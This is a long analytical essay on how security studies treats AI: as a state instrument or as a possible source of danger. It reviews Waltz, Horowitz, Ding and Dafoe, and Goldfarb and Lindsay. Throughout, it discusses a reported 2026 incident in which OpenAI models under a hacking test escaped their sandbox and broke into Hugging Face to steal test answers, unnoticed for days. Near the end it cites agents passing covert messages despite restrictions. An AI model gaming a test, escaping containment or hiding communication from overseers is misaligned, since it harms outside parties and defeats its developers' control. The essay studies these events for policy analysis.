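# State-centrism and the tool framing of AI in security studies

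## What state-centrism and the tool framing claim

Security studies is the branch of political science that deals with war, deterrence, arms and a growing list of other dangers. Much of its writing on artificial intelligence makes two assumptions. State-centrism treats states as the main actors in world politics and explains events by their interests, power and fears. The tool framing treats AI as an instrument and attributes its effects to the intentions and skill of whoever uses it. Scholars who hold both assumptions tend to ask which governments gain from AI, who might turn it into a weapon, and whether rivalry over it could lead to war.

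Critics respond that AI systems may themselves become a source of danger by behaving in ways that no government or other user wanted, and that scholars who start from these assumptions will be slow to notice. Defenders argue that people still decide which systems to build and what to connect them to, so research should still focus on people.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the choice matters. Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent had run the whole operation. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Typically, software gives a language model a task, runs the command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats. This agent got in through a malicious dataset,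 collected passwords and keys, and spread through several clusters of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know who had sent it, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published four days later, still identified no culprit.

Suppose an official had to brief a minister that week. Neither account accused a foreign government, but the official could sensibly have suspected one. The previous November, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its model Claude, a case Hendrix (2026) raised with two policy researchers in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. On that hypothesis, a state used AI to carry out an attack, and the minister would want to know which state it was, what it was after, and how to deter the next attempt.

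On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills, with their usual refusals turned down, when they broke out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to do this, and *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not know about it for several days. There was therefore no foreign government to deter, and a minister who had retaliated on the earlier guess would have hit the wrong party. Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished the models from a state attacker using its own logs, which, as the security company Trend Micro pointed out, record behaviour but not intent.

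Hendrix noted that many observers took OpenAI's statement as an attempt to shift blame from its executives and engineers onto its AI. The dispute no longer involved states, but people were still arguing about whether the models were tools.

### States as the units of theory

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, gave state-centrism its most careful defence. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images", which most scholars now call levels of analysis. The first puts the cause in human nature, the second in the internal make-up of states, and the third in anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. An analyst can likewise attribute a government's heavy spending on military AI to an ambitious president, to an arms industry with friends in parliament, or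 to fear of a rival that is doing the same and that no higher authority will restrain.

Waltz thought more than one of these could be true. He later explained that the word "image" suggests that an analyst has to filter out some things to concentrate on whatever seems fundamental. For Waltz, that was the system of states, which he saw as the framework within which leaders and governments act.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz turned this into a theory by borrowing from microeconomics. An economist can explain much about prices by assuming that firms seek profit under competition, without describing how any particular firm is run. Waltz assumed that states seek to survive, and asked how they behave when each has to look after itself. He chose states as the units because the most powerful of them set the terms on which everyone else operates, though he knew that companies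 and international organisations also matter.

Such a theory treats technology as something states have more or less of. John Ruggie, discussing the book in *Continuity and Transformation* (1983), quotes Waltz listing technical advances and radically transformed weapons among the things that change while the system persists. In a 2000 article, Waltz called nuclear weaponry perhaps the greatest change of its kind in history, but still placed it at the level of the units because it altered how some states protect themselves without changing the fact that each must protect itself. On this view, AI could matter a great deal as a weapon, or as a general-purpose technology that spreads through an economy as electricity did. It could even make a state a great power or end its standing as one, and Waltz did count the number of great powers as part of the system's structure. But AI would still matter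 as something states possess. An AI system that acted on its own account would have no place in the theory unless it became a major actor.

This omission is less of a fault than it looks, if one takes Waltz at his word about scope. When the political scientist Colin Elman asked whether such theories could also explain foreign policy, Waltz replied that they do so poorly at best, because a theory marks out the domain to which it applies. A theory of prices doesn't explain factory fires, but that doesn't imply that factories don't burn. In the same way, a follower of Waltz can leave runaway AI out of the theory without implying anything about how dangerous it is.

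### AI as an instrument

The tool framing rests on instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of technology that a device has no aims beyond those of its user. (Philosophers of science use the same word for an unrelated view about theories.) A hammer fits this view easily, but so does a heat-seeking missile, which changes course after launch without further human input. The aim of bringing down a particular aircraft was still the pilot's, and if the missile hits an airliner instead, the explanation will be a bad decision by the pilot or bad work by the manufacturer. Instrumentalism can therefore account for tools that move by themselves and tools that fail. It has trouble only with a device that persistently steers toward something no designer or user intended.

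A version of the idea appears in Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, an assessment of Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala's book on AI and theories of international relations. AI, Arsenault wrote, could not at that time act independently beyond its programmed instructions, and therefore had no agency. (She nonetheless faulted the book for never asking whether non-human agency might one day upset the realist assumption that states are the primary actors, and cited Ryan Kiggins, who had argued that increasingly autonomous weapons oblige the field to reconsider what an actor is.)

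The claim that AI does not act independently now looks weak. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion contained more than 17,000 recorded events, and no person chose them individually. The conclusion that AI lacks agency could still be right. A missile also acts independently after launch. An instrumentalist can concede any amount of unsupervised activity and still maintain that the aim came from a person. Other scholars reject the choice between human and machine agency and say that people and machines share it.

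Burton takes a more modest position in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, arguing that existing theories of international relations can explain AI. Burton assumes that technologies are embedded in human, social and political systems, which scholars already know a fair amount about. This position is much easier to defend than instrumentalism but proves much less. A nuclear reactor, for example, is thoroughly embedded in human institutions and can still melt down while its operators are trying to prevent it.

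### Three separate claims

In arguments about AI and security, state-centrism and the tool framing usually arrive with a conclusion about priorities attached. Written out, the package looks like this:

- States are the right units for explaining world politics.
- AI is an instrument of whoever uses it.
- Misuse, arms racing and interstate war therefore deserve attention first.

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state intends and uses AI to bring about. State-centrism and the tool framing don't by themselves justify putting it ahead of harm that nobody intends. That ranking needs a further premise, that unintended harm is rarer, smaller, further off or harder to do anything about. The premise may well be true, but it is a claim about AI systems and the people who run them, and it doesn't follow from Waltz's theory of international politics or from the view that AI is a tool.

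Some people accept state-centrism without the tool framing. Vinh Nguyen, a veteran of the US national security establishment now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Hendrix that no global conversation about governing AI is possible unless the United States and China come together. That view of the politics is thoroughly state-centred, but Nguyen also said that frontier models can act autonomously on long tasks, and that developers must keep them controllable and aligned. These positions are compatible because a government can face a runaway AI system much as it faces an epidemic, which no rival designed, and its response will still depend on power and mistrust.

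The tool view does not require a focus on states. Burton points to research on "data colonialism", on AI as an extractive industry, and on racial bias in the data behind it. Scholars in these traditions care at least as much about companies, classes and empires as about states, and they explain AI by human interests. Burton does the same when he argues that talk of an existential threat from superintelligence serves political and commercial purposes, including funding for new military AI projects.

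Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford whom Hendrix interviewed alongside Nguyen, comes close to accepting both assumptions but rejects much of the usual agenda. Webster treats Washington and Beijing as central players and AI models as things people use for particular jobs at a particular cost. But he said the idea of a single "AI race" is incoherent until somebody specifies its goal. The two governments could already severely damage each other's networks if they were willing to go to war, and in his view the new danger they share comes from criminals, terrorists and others who previously lacked the means. This view keeps misuse near the top of the agenda and gives racing and war lower priority.

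A researcher could also share these priorities without accepting either assumption. They might think that companies now matter more than states and that AI systems will some day pursue their own goals, but still want to start with criminals because criminals already pose a threat. Ndzendze and Marwala made a similar argument about timing. According to Arsenault, they held that the AI systems then in use were "narrow", able to learn only a specific task, and so gave no reason to fear that superintelligent AI would soon replace traditional actors. This argument holds only as long as that description of AI systems remains accurate.

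So evidence against one of these claims may not weaken the others. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, counts at most against the claim that AI is an instrument, and has no bearing on whether states are the right units for a theory of war.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered people using AI unethically, most clearly when they meant harm, such as by faking video for political disruption or using drones as flying bombs. Accidents covered AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing.

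Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the categories of accident and misuse left out a good deal, because both cover only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors and may involve no culprit or fault. Their example is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, both would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

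To tell the categories apart, they ask what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. For an accident, it is an engineer's competence, patience or caution. For a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour barely reduces the danger, so it makes more sense to ask what made the situation so dangerous than what triggered the harm.

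Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in an accident produced by structural pressures. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

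The Hugging Face intrusion is also hard to classify. Misuse is a poor fit because Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. The intrusion may be partly structural, since OpenAI said the stricter controls it imposed afterwards slowed its research. The Uber engineers faced a similar trade-off, though OpenAI's statement does not prove that haste had loosened its earlier controls. Under the 2019 definitions, the intrusion was mostly an accident, because AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

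### Malfunctions and unwanted goals

The word "accident" accurately describes both a system that breaks and one that functions properly but toward the wrong goal, though the two call for different precautions.

The second is called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. "Pursues" here means that the system keeps working toward an outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first, which need not involve feelings or consciousness. Misalignment can happen without a bug in the ordinary sense, because developers train a modern AI system toward an objective rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system develops its own strategies for getting there. According to an article in the trade publication HSToday, developers may specify the objective badly, the system may learn it incorrectly, or it may carry it out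 in a way nobody expected.

Once a mechanic has repaired a failed brake, it will not look for another way to fail, and improving a brake makes it safer. Improving an AI system that pursues an unwanted goal can make it more dangerous, because the system treats each barrier as a problem to solve, and a more capable system solves more of them. Such a system is also harder to inspect, since a sufficiently capable one might behave well during a test because doing so serves its goal, whereas a worn brake is just as worn during an inspection.

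OpenAI's account of July reads much more like the second situation than like the failure of a worn-out part. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access. They used a lot of computation looking for a way out, found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. Then they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

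Alan Woodward, one of the experts Scientific American consulted, denied that the agent had really been running amok, and he has a point, because OpenAI had set the models a hacking test and they were trying to pass it. The developers wanted to measure hacking skill, but the models pursued correct answers, including stolen ones. By the definition above, that gap is misalignment of a narrow kind. An instrumentalist can fairly add that people reduced the models' refusals, left other safeguards off and built a test environment with a security hole.

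Loss of control is a further step, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. A misaligned system on a sealed computer is still under control, and one that escapes may be brought back under control within days. In July, the models acted for days without OpenAI's staff knowing, which was a temporary loss of control. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it out, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part.

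## AI as a general-purpose technology of state power

The best-known theories of AI and international security were developed to explain which countries AI would make stronger and how quickly, not incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. They draw mostly on history, and they broadly agree that inventing a technology matters less than using it well, which is the job of armies, firms and governments.

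### An enabler, not a weapon

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), argued that AI is an "enabler" that engineers can build into many other things, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Horowitz rejected the comparison to a new kind of munition, which defence specialists sometimes made, because a missile has only one purpose. The same sort of image recognition can tag holiday photographs or pick out objects in drone video, as the Pentagon was trying to do in Project Maven. Other AI systems can steer uncrewed vehicles or help a commander coordinate a battle.

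If AI is an enabler, we can't infer much about who benefits from who has it. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. Horowitz explains such differences with adoption-capacity theory, which he developed earlier for military innovations in general. The theory considers how much an innovation costs and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether commercial firms also make the underlying technology. An innovation is disruptive if it changes what a military thinks its main job is, or if it threatens the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

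An innovation that costs a lot but suits existing habits favours countries that are already rich and powerful. One that requires a military to reorganise can hurt them, because a successful military has little reason to believe it needs to change. Horowitz considers this one of the main ways the balance of power shifts.

His main example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918, when it also led the world in battleship warfare, and its officers valued the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power, and this use transformed naval warfare. Other navies found it difficult to copy them even after everyone knew how carriers should be used, and the Soviet Union tried for decades without success.

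Horowitz worried that the United States would end up like the Royal Navy. Project Maven was easy to accept because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten any high-status job. The X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, might have threatened several, and the military declined to fund it. The theory does make it tempting to infer disruption from failure after the fact. (Horowitz concedes a version of this about arguments from military culture, since it can be hard to know whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried.)

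Horowitz didn't know how fast military AI would spread, so he worked through two scenarios. In the fast one, the AI that armies need resembles the AI that companies sell. Firms in many countries develop or copy it, researchers publish their methods, and running a trained algorithm takes far less computing power than training it. Leads are then hard to keep, and the gaps narrow between the United States and China and among other countries. Armies with systems of similar quality may go back to competing on quantity, with swarms of cheap drones. Horowitz compared this scenario to the late nineteenth-century competition over steel and chemicals, which involved many countries and companies, rather than to the two-sided race to the moon.

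In the slow scenario, the most valuable military AI has no civilian counterpart. Retailers, for example, don't need software that can run a battle while an enemy jams and deceives it. Rivals would have to steal such software or develop their own, and the cost of computing might exclude all but the wealthiest states. Competition would then be mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

Both scenarios produce a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. If AI spreads slowly, governments fear that a rival will gain an advantage they can't copy, and if it spreads fast, they have to hurry to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is also much harder to observe than the building of an aircraft carrier, so governments will tend to assume the worst. Companies greatly affect how fast this happens, but mainly as suppliers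 that governments can draw on.

### Diffusion and the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that how quickly a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy matters more than where the breakthroughs happen. The country that does this best can sustain higher growth for decades, and eventually turns its wealth into military and political influence. The "leading-sector" account, which Ding argues against, focuses on breakthroughs because it holds that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

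Ding tests the two accounts on three industrial revolutions. Leading-sector theorists attribute Britain's rise in the first to industries such as cotton textiles. Ding gives more weight to mechanisation across many trades, and to the mechanics who could adapt machines to each one. In the second, Germany excelled in chemicals and other science-based industries, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes the American lead to the broad spread of machine tools and standardised manufacturing.

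Japan's challenge in the late twentieth century is probably his best case, because the leading-sector account led to a clear forecast that failed. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economic power, which did not happen. The United States got more productivity out of computers than its industrial rivals, partly because its universities adjusted faster to the demand for computing skills.

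Ding's main measure of a country's prospects is the breadth of its engineering education. For AI, the number of institutions that can train competent engineers matters much more than a few famous researchers or record-setting models. China looks weaker by such measures than its reputation suggests. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his finding that the country is much worse at spreading technology than mainstream accounts imply.

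In a 2025 podcast interview for the think tank ECIPE, Ding said his book was not a complete explanation of Britain's rise. It addresses how technology drove that rise, assuming it did. The theory therefore can't be used to judge whether technology mattered more than factors such as empire or finance. It also rests on only three cases, and the general-purpose technology is much easier to identify after the revolution is over.

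### What electricity did to armies and navies

Ding had already applied this thinking to war in *Engines of Power* (2021), written with Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk. *Engines of Power* starts with the definition economists use, in which a general-purpose technology has great room for continual improvement, has many different uses in many different places, and pays off through changes in the things around it. Screws don't qualify because, although they are everywhere, they only fasten things together. Factory electrification meets the definition, and it also shows why the payoff takes so long. Owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came once they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

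From this Ding and Dafoe derive three expectations about war. The military effects of a general-purpose technology should be broad, partly indirect, and late.

Electricity fits the first well. Navies used it for searchlights, signalling, radio and firing guns, and by 1914 about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one central control. Contemporaries had expected something more dramatic, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined an electrical machine that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Others expected too little. Bradley Fiske, an officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

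The indirect effects came through factories. Electric motors went from supplying less than 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, which made mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were producing 30,000 a year. The effects also came late. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, but Germany's air force did not have complete radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to absorb radio, partly because ships' captains disliked a device that let people on land give them orders, the kind of organizational resistance Horowitz describes.

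Ding and Dafoe add a claim about who gains, the "industrial dependency hypothesis". Civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so most of the talent and equipment is in civilian hands, and an army does well only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia. Russia's armed forces paid for electrical research, trained specialists, and in 1904 were the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, but Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for essential parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans, who could read detailed Russian marching orders, took 100,000 prisoners.

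Russia may have been so poor and badly organised that it would have struggled with any new technology. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside war. Russia did much better with these, building eighteen diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any foreign design. The comparison is clever but limited. A poor country can concentrate its few good engineers on one kind of ship but not on everything electrical, so general backwardness would produce much the same pattern. Ding and Dafoe also note that a single case doesn't generalise far.

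They nevertheless draw some lessons for AI. They argue that analysts pay too much attention to autonomous weapons and too little to logistics, intelligence and factory output. If AI follows electricity's timeline, counting from deep learning's breakthroughs in the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They also doubt that AI would narrow the military gap between states as it does in Horowitz's fast scenario, because buying a single AI system does not spread the technology throughout an army.

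### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay examine individual decisions within an organisation, dividing each into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, whether about the future or about what a blurry photograph shows. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI system may estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

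Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. What goes with prediction is good data and judgment, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect both to become more valuable. They sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful, reliable data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals easy to specify** | Automation works well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
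| **Goals hard to specify** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Suppose a drone films a line of trucks, and a commander has to decide whether to strike. The video is the data, and the prediction is the software's estimate of the probability, *p*, that the trucks carry rockets rather than food. The commander must then judge how good it would be to destroy a rocket convoy (*B*) and how bad it would be to destroy an aid convoy (*C*). Striking makes sense only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If destroying an aid convoy is nine times as bad as destroying a rocket convoy is good, *p* must be more than 90 per cent.

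Suppose software analysing video of a convoy gives a 95 per cent probability that it is a military target, and the commander strikes. Next week there is a ceasefire, and a wrongful strike could restart the war. If that makes a wrongful strike thirty times as bad as missing a real target, the threshold for attacking rises to almost 97 per cent. The same prediction then no longer justifies an attack, even though the video and the software have not changed. The software can also assess hundreds of convoys where analysts once managed a few, so a badly chosen threshold does much more damage than it used to. If the software flags two hundred convoys at 95 per cent and its estimates are accurate, about ten of them are carrying food.

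The enemy will also adapt, perhaps by moving rockets in food trucks, which makes the data less reliable, or by parking them beside a school, which makes the judgment harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore doubt the common forecast that AI will make wars fast and decisive. They think wars could just as easily become longer and more controversial, with each side trying to confuse and divide the people who direct the other's machines. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), the longer academic version, again concludes that AI makes the human element in war more important.

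The conclusion that AI makes people more important rests on a forecast about how much of war will resist automation. If the commander can write down in advance exactly when to strike, a machine can apply the rule to every convoy, and the people who used to decide case by case have much less to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge this but expect such cases to be rare in combat. The economic model behind their argument leaves the outcome more open. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that in complex environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible.

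### Where AI systems drop out

Horowitz explicitly limited his article to narrow AI. He described a continuum of AI systems, from narrow ones such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo to superintelligence, and mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent system might eliminate humanity as an unintended result of its programming. Horowitz thought narrow systems were the most likely to affect militaries over the next two decades, and noted that experts disagreed about whether general AI was fairly close or hundreds of years away.

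Leaving out general AI because experts disagreed about it was a reasonable way to limit an article in 2018, but disagreement is a strange reason to exclude a possibility altogether. Experts also disagreed about how narrow military AI would develop, and Horowitz responded by writing two scenarios, so he could have added a third for general AI. He does return to it briefly as something a country might develop first and use to lock in its lead, which he thought unlikely, but even there he treats it as the winning country's possession.

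The omission is built into the theories' structure as well as their choice of topic. In adoption-capacity theory, AI affects world politics when a military adopts it and learns to use it, so the explanation starts with adoption. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody had adopted them for that purpose. Even precise measurements of the models' cost and disruptiveness would not explain what happened that weekend. Ding's theory, which runs from skills to diffusion to productivity, has the same gap. Ding and Dafoe note that some AI differs from electricity in its autonomy, but they mention this as a caution about the analogy and build nothing on it.

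The gap in Goldfarb and Lindsay's account is smaller and easier to locate. They allow for many accidents, including weapons that kill the wrong people or react to false warnings, but treat these as failures of prediction or of people who didn't understand the machine's limits. They describe the highest act of judgment as defining the "utility function", the statement of what is worth having and what to give up for it, and they give that job to humans. Up to a point, one can describe the July intrusion in these terms, as a badly specified goal. But their account leaves out misalignment that arises in training, where the commander has chosen the right values for *B* and *C* but the machine acts on different ones.

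Like Waltz, these scholars can leave out such cases without implying that they can't happen. Their work explains a lot about why one army uses drones better than another.

### Horowitz in 2026

After two years in charge of Pentagon policy on emerging capabilities, Horowitz returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which examines whether AI will make nuclear war more likely. Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed rivals have no rational incentive to strike first or escalate.

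Horowitz still treats AI as a general-purpose technology and still holds that what organisations do with it matters more than the technology itself. Most of what he adds is about psychology. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much, a mistake known as automation bias. He cites the Patriot missile crews who hit friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system misidentified the planes. Disappointment can then produce the opposite error, a "trust gap", as when Union generals in the American Civil War kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology works, which he calls calibration. AI in nuclear early warning could therefore be dangerous at first and helpful later.

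A government unsure of its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, may fear that an AI-assisted attack will destroy its leadership before anyone can order a response. It might then plan to launch on the first warning, or give local commanders permission to fire, whereas a government confident that it could retaliate can wait, however fast the enemy moves. Horowitz suggests that automation would tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States. He also worries that autocrats, who distrust their own soldiers, may like needing fewer of them.

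In an interview on Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he raised the possibility that Russia and China, which have feared an American first strike for decades, also doubt their ability to retaliate. If they do, the reassuring half of his argument may apply to very few countries.

The 2026 article again leaves out general AI, which Horowitz defines as AI that can follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. His main reason is now that "AI" is a moving target, because people stop applying the word once a machine can do the task, as happened with draughts, chess and Go. He concludes that it is better to study specific uses. This is good advice about terminology, but it has no bearing on what a system that fits his definition would do. Disagreement about timelines, previously his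 main reason, still appears elsewhere in the article, where he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be doing mathematical research in about forty-five years, though it took less than ten.

Calibration also assumes that a system has a fairly steady level of reliability, which people gradually discover by using it. This holds for rifles, but it would not hold for a system that behaved one way under test and another way in service, since each reassuring test would make people trust it more than they should. In the interview, Horowitz proposed to presume that military systems basically work, because otherwise armed forces would not field them, though the system the Patriot crews used had also been fielded. He acknowledged that he could be proved wrong if many small uses of AI, each pretty good but imperfect, interacted to create a risk that is hard to describe,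 let alone measure.

### Agents that do a day's work

AI agents can now often finish, without help, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This somewhat challenges all of these theories, though not equally.

The first problem is that the limit Horowitz set on his subject no longer holds. In 2018 he wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task with no prospect of doing anything else, and set general AI aside. An agent that takes a loosely worded request, plans the work and writes whatever programs it needs is certainly not narrow in that sense, and it comes very close to what he defined as general AI. He had expected narrow systems to matter most for about twenty years, but general-purpose agents appeared in fewer than ten.

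Horowitz's theory of adoption applies better to agents, because it concerns how expensive and difficult a technology is to adopt, and agents change both. They might write the software that connects old equipment to new, which would make adoption cheaper for everybody. They might also threaten far more careers than a carrier drone did, and so meet fiercer resistance. The theory could explain either result.

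Ding and Dafoe are more open to being proved wrong, because they gave a rough date. Electricity spread slowly since people had to train electricians, invent complementary machines and rebuild factories. If agents can do much of the equivalent engineering, the wait could be much shorter than forty years, and a country short of engineers might rent agents instead. The number of engineers a country trains would then predict less than it used to. But finishing a programming task is very different from changing how an army fights, and more electricians would not have made those ships' captains like the radio. Ding and Dafoe also allowed that technologies in general may be spreading faster than they once did, so a quicker timetable would damage their forecast for the 2050s more than their theory. The useful evidence will come from armies and factories rather than from tests of the models.

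The hardest case is Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour between machine prediction and human judgment. If the commander in the bridge example tells an AI agent to keep the route safe and report in the evening, the agent must decide during the day which footage to examine, which trucks to ignore, and how certain it needs to be. By their definition, these decisions are judgments, so the agent has made every judgment except the commander's initial one in setting the task.

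They could reply that the morning's instruction is now more valuable than ever because so much depends on it. That seems right, but human judgment can become more valuable while humans make a shrinking share of the decisions, so its greater importance no longer implies greater human control. James Johnson's warning for CSIS, that the line between machine prediction and human judgment would blur, describes this situation better than the two-by-two table does. Whether the situation is dangerous depends on how faithfully agents carry out what people meant, and the theory assumes they do so faithfully.

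## The case that the tool framing is correct

Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory holds only if AI agents faithfully do what people meant, but the tool framing doesn't depend on that condition. Its defenders can admit that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for and still hold that security scholars should study the people who built those agents, paid for them and put them on a network. Many commentators took this position after the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, agreed about the word but granted that AI systems still pose risks.

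Several independent arguments support the tool framing. Some are about the systems that exist now, while others would apply to almost any machine, however intelligent.

### Every system has an owner

Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and a data centre is easier to find than terrorists or a foreign army in hiding. Someone owns the chips, pays for the electricity and decides which networks the model can reach. According to the attribution argument, courts and governments can hold that owner responsible for what the model does, and the owner can switch it off.

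Governments have already noticed how easily they can reach the companies that own AI systems. Early in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a national security threat, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026), an announcement for a panel on who controls AI and on whose terms. The designation was possible because the AI had a corporate owner that the government could act against.

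In practice there may be several owners. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, complained to Fortune (2026) of "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the end user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Suppose a bank rents a model from a laboratory, a contractor builds an agent on top of it, and a clerk gives the agent a vague instruction that leads it to wipe a supplier's records. Each of them controlled part of what happened. This does little to weaken the attribution argument, since Crawford also thinks that somebody is responsible and should answer for it. But the law needs to be clearer. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers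 should make this clear, which suggests that it isn't clear now. The problem is worse between states. Arsenault lists the difficulty of attributing attacks by autonomous weapons among the reasons governments find AI especially worrying.

The more serious problem is that the tool framing is a claim about explanation, not responsibility. If a tiger escapes from a zoo, the zoo is liable, and should be, but its accounts are little help in predicting where the tiger will go next. Knowing who owns something is useful for deciding who should pay and who should act, but being owned doesn't make it a tool.

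The off switch is a separate matter. It works only if the owner knows that something is wrong, and in July OpenAI's staff went several days without knowing. It also works only if the owner has all the copies. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them from everyone who has downloaded them. (Each copy still runs on somebody's computer, but that somebody may be a criminal, or may not know it is there.)

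The legal half of the argument should hold for far more capable systems, since a court can fine a company however capable its product is. The off-switch half applies mostly to today's systems. An off switch would be much less useful against a system that could hide what it was doing or copy itself to machines its owner doesn't control.

### Who has done the harm so far

Another argument for the framing is that people directed the AI in reported attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least seventeen organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort them. That November it reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in that campaign, but people chose the targets and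 wanted the stolen information.

The harms that nobody directed look small next to these. By early September 2026, Techdirt had counted three major incidents in which agents got out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software. Kapoor and Narayanan add details that came out later, such as agents under evaluation using an old wiki to pass messages to one another despite restrictions, and agents attacking a software repository to try to upload malicious code. They judge that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) asks whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats, and a defender of the tool framing could cite this record to answer yes.

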